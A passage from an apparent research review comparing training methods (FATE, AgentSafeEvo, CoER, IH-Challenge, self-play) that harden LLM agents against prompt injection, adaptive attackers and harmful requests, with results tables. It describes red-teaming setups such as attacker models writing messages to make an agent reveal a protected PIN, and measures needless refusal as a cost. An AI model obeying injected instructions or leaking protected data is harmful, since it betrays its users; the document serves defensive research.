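The combined score in step 4 is

$$r=\sum_{m=1}^{4} w_m z_m-\lambda\,\max_m\, w_m(1-z_m)$$

where z stands for the four scores, w for their weights, and λ for the size of the penalty on the worst shortfall. For a legitimate task under attack, security has a weight of 0.35, task completion 0.30, avoiding needless refusal 0.15 and tool use 0.20. Take λ = 1 and two corrections with perfect scores for refusal and tool use. One is fully secure but scores only 0.6 for the task, which gives 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. The other scores 0.8 for security and 0.9 for the task, which gives 0.90 − 0.07 = 0.83, so FATE prefers it. A flat refusal would already have failed the limit for task completion.

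However, Step 4 sets no minimum for security. If all eight corrections are insecure, one of them can still become a training example unless the check on tool use rejects it. The model also trains on prompts that contain the failed run and the checker's feedback, but in ordinary use it sees only the task, so what it learns has to transfer to prompts without that information.

Yin and colleagues tested FATE on two benchmarks, using separate tasks for training and testing. AgentDojo consists of legitimate tasks, such as banking and travel planning, in which some of the data contain an outsider's instructions. AgentHarm consists mainly of requests that an agent should refuse. The table shows results after two rounds for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, alongside other ways of training it:

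| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Harmful requests obeyed | Harmful requests properly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% | 15.6% |
| Longer ordinary training | 78.1% | 15.4% | 67.2% | 21.9% |
| On the failed runs themselves | 83.4% | 10.8% | 75.0% | 12.5% |
| On its own corrections, unchecked | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| On the most secure corrections | 55.2% | 28.6% | 14.1% | 70.3% |
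| On a stronger model's corrections | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% | 73.4% |
| FATE | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% | 81.2% |

Training on the failed runs as demonstrations made the model worse. Choosing corrections by security alone was almost as good as FATE at stopping attacks, but the model completed far fewer tasks. With FATE, the model completed 83.6% of ordinary tasks, up from 74.2%, and needless refusals fell from 10.4% to 8.2%. Four other models with roughly 8 to 14 billion parameters improved by similar amounts.

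FATE cut successful attacks by 33.5% and harmful compliance by 82.6% compared with the untrained model, not with strong baselines as the paper's abstract reports. A run-time defence that filters the agent's tools, without any training, brought successful attacks down to 55.2%, though the agent completed fewer tasks than with FATE (31.2%).

More than half of the attacks still succeeded after the repair. Stricter limits in step 4 lowered the attack success rate only to 51.8%, and task completion fell to 33.4%. Writing more corrections per failure also helped, but going from eight to sixteen added little. The attack success rate was 63.8% with one correction per failure, 54.0% with eight and 53.2% with sixteen.

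The repaired model also outperformed several much larger models at judging whether other agents' recorded runs were safe or unsafe. It classified 77.8% of the runs correctly on a benchmark not used in its training. But the comparison leaves out the original Qwen3-8B, so it's unclear how much of this ability came from FATE.

None of the alternatives in the table trained on a large stored collection of safe behaviour, and none reused the first round's failures in the second round. The experiment is good evidence that checked corrections work, but it doesn't show whether the failures have to be fresh.

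### Fixed and learning attackers compared

In *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), one copy of Qwen3-8B acts as an attacker and writes complete tasks that contain harmful content. A second copy acts as a defender and attempts each task several times. A larger model judges every attempt. The defender gains one point for staying safe and one for doing the legitimate part of the task, and loses a point for failing at either. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average score.

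In the control condition, the attacker was frozen after its initial training on about 20,000 examples. It still wrote new tasks throughout, so the defender never trained on a fixed list. The comparison therefore tests only whether continuing to train the attacker helps.

The full method has another component, which gives more weight to tasks on which the defender's attempts vary. To see why this might matter, consider how the defender learns. The algorithm compares the attempts at one task with each other:

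$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\mu}{\sigma}$$

R is the reward for attempt j, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that task. The advantage A determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the attempt. If four attempts receive rewards of −2, −2, −2 and 2, the last has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others −0.6. If all four receive −2, the algorithm sets every advantage to zero. The attacker then gets its highest possible reward for a task from which the defender learns nothing.

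The next table separates the two components. The first two rows show successful attacks on two safety benchmarks, and the remaining rows show accuracy on planning tasks in a simulated household (ALFWorld) and on questions that need several tools in sequence (ToolHop).

| Benchmark | Untrained | Frozen attacker | Learning attacker | Learning attacker, weighted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 49.1% | 31.0% | 22.9% | 17.8% |
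| MCP Security Bench | 60.4% | 38.6% | 32.9% | 31.3% |
| ALFWorld | 30.3% | 30.9% | 36.7% | 43.7% |
| ToolHop | 21.8% | 39.4% | 40.1% | 48.0% |

Most of the gain in safety came from training against the frozen attacker. Letting the attacker learn lowered the attack success rate by another 6 to 8 percentage points. But on AgentDojo, 6.7% of attacks succeeded against the agent trained with the frozen attacker, compared with 6.2% for the full method. The agent trained with the frozen attacker also scored slightly higher on a test of calling functions correctly, at 66.7% compared with 66.0%.

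Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, began with a fixed set of attack templates instead. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B against either the templates alone or both the templates and an attacker that learns, and tested each version in seven kinds of tool environment. Some test attacks were fixed, and others came from a model that adapts to what the agent does during a run. A task counts as safely completed only if the agent finishes it and the attack fails.

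| Training | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Tasks safely completed under adaptive attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% | 77.9% |
| Fixed templates | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% | 75.6% |
| Learning attacker | 4.6% | 28.1% | 52.9% | 80.0% |
| Learning attacker, plus earlier versions of both sides | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% | 79.2% |
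| The same, then stored demonstrations | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% | 80.5% |

Training with the templates worked almost as well against fixed attacks as training with a learning attacker. Training with the learning attacker worked modestly better against adaptive attacks, and its advantage grew when training also included earlier versions of the attacker and the defender. The results are averages over three test runs of the same trained models, so they don't show how much the outcome would vary between training runs.

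By far the largest improvement came from the last step, which uses a fixed dataset. Zhang and colleagues had two stronger models attempt the training tasks while the trained attackers interfered. Separate programs checked every run and kept only those in which the attack failed and the task succeeded. These runs, plus some successful runs without an attack, made up a dataset of 5,760 demonstrations. Training on it for one pass cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 25.8% to 0.2%, which is two or three of 1,187 cases.

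This fits Foster and colleagues' earlier result that fixed data can be enough when the expert makes almost no mistakes and the learner can copy it. But the demonstrations still depended on the learning attacker. With equal amounts of data and training, the agent did better when the demonstrations came from runs against the trained attackers, and better still when it had first trained against a learning attacker. A stronger model is also not always a better source of corrections, since its corrections were less effective than FATE's self-written ones.

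Chat models show a similar pattern. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one version of Qwen2.5-14B on stored attack prompts and another through self-play, in which the model played both attacker and defender. Both versions also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve their general abilities. On the hardest set of disguised harmful requests, the original model gave harmful answers to 74.2%, the model trained on stored prompts to 50.5%, and the self-play model to 37.2%. On a set of well-known jailbreak prompts, the two trained models had nearly equal rates of harmful answers, at 10.4% and 10.6%.

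The model trained on stored prompts answered 98.8% of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 96.9% for the self-play model, so self-play led to more than twice as many refusals. Without the ordinary conversations, self-play also took 44 to 48% longer. The model trained on stored prompts quickly became almost perfect on its training attacks but did worse than the self-play model on most of the other safety tests, which Liu and colleagues interpret as overfitting.

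### Stored tasks with fresh attacks

Developers can fix part of a training example in advance and generate the rest during training. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to follow trusted instructions when less trusted ones conflict with them. Each stored task contains a trusted instruction, such as never to reveal a certain PIN, and a short program that checks whether an answer obeys it. During training, an attacker model writes the conflicting message by testing drafts on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revising them. The attacker isn't trained, but its messages still get harder to resist because it tests them on a model that keeps improving.

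The stored part solves the problem of labels because a check such as "the answer must not contain this PIN" stays valid whatever the attacker writes, much like a satisfaction function for a single output. Average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1% over 16 tests, and from 44% to 100% on an internal set of stored attacks against agents. Scores on science and mathematics questions hardly changed, but the model's win rate in ordinary conversation against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

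Part of the dataset consists of harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these requests out, robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

New human attackers, who could revise their attempts and earned a bonus for success, broke 11.7% of the tasks with the finished model, compared with 36.2% with the original, although they tried more often. A newly trained attacker model had little success at first, but its success rate kept rising as it trained against the frozen defender. Adding a second check of every answer slowed this rise. As with the repaired Go programs, a perfect score on stored attacks did not guarantee safety against an attacker that could keep learning. The paper doesn't include a version trained on fixed messages, so its results don't show how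 much the fresh ones contributed.

### States from which the model almost never succeeds

An agent can learn from its own attempts only if some of them succeed. *Where RL Breaks* (Wang and Chen, 2026) studies what happens when they rarely do. Its tasks are questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, not safety tasks, but it uses the same learning algorithm as AgentSafeEvo. If only 1% of attempts at a question succeed, a group of eight attempts contains a success about 8% of the time. In the other 92% of cases, all the rewards are equal, so the advantages are zero.

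In a model with 1 billion parameters trained on school mathematics, the short phrases that predicted a wrong answer were often ones such as "there's a mistake". Late in training, attempts containing one of these phrases succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the rest. Over 210 training steps, overall accuracy on the training questions rose from 0.2% to 47%, but the share of attempts containing one of the phrases stayed between 5% and 7%. The success rate of those attempts rose only as fast as the average.

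For 46% of the affected questions, another attempt in the same group was correct. Training therefore included examples of how to reach the right answer, but the model still didn't learn to avoid the bad states.

Wang and Chen then searched the original training text for passages containing the same phrases. They trained the model on 35 million tokens (roughly, word pieces) of these passages and repeated the reinforcement learning unchanged. As a control, they used an equal amount of text found with neutral phrases such as "step 1". On school mathematics, a partly trained version of the small model scored 38.2% with the targeted text, 36.2% with the neutral text and 37.4% with neither. Each score is the average of three runs, which typically differ by about a point. The targeted text gave better results than the neutral text in 10 of 11 settings.

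The gains are small, and adding text can also lower scores. On a mixture of tasks, the fully trained small model scored 51.5% with the targeted text and 52.6% without it. For the larger Qwen3-4B, adding 35 million tokens raised the average score before reinforcement learning from 37.5% to 40.5%, but adding a billion lowered it to 18.8%.

Missing skills were easier to repair than bad habits. None of Qwen3-4B's 56 attempts containing "the inverse of A" had succeeded. After the added text, the phrase appeared in 2,219 attempts, and half of them succeeded. For the small model, the success rate of attempts containing "Let's recheck" rose only from 5.6% to 6.3%. Text can show a model how to invert a matrix, but not what it got wrong in a particular question. The neutral text raised success from the bad states by a similar amount overall, so the choice of text explains only part of the improvement.

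Safety repair probably has the same limit, since FATE has nothing good to select if the model never writes a safe and useful correction. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that weak models may fail at this step. Among the six sizes of Qwen3 they tested, the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) improved least. After repair, 71.8% of attacks still succeeded against it, compared with 38.4% against the largest (32 billion). FATE can ease the problem by showing the model its failed run and the checker's feedback, which may prompt a correction that the model would not have found by trying again. The demonstrations in CoER supply the whole safe run, but they require a stronger model that can already produce one.
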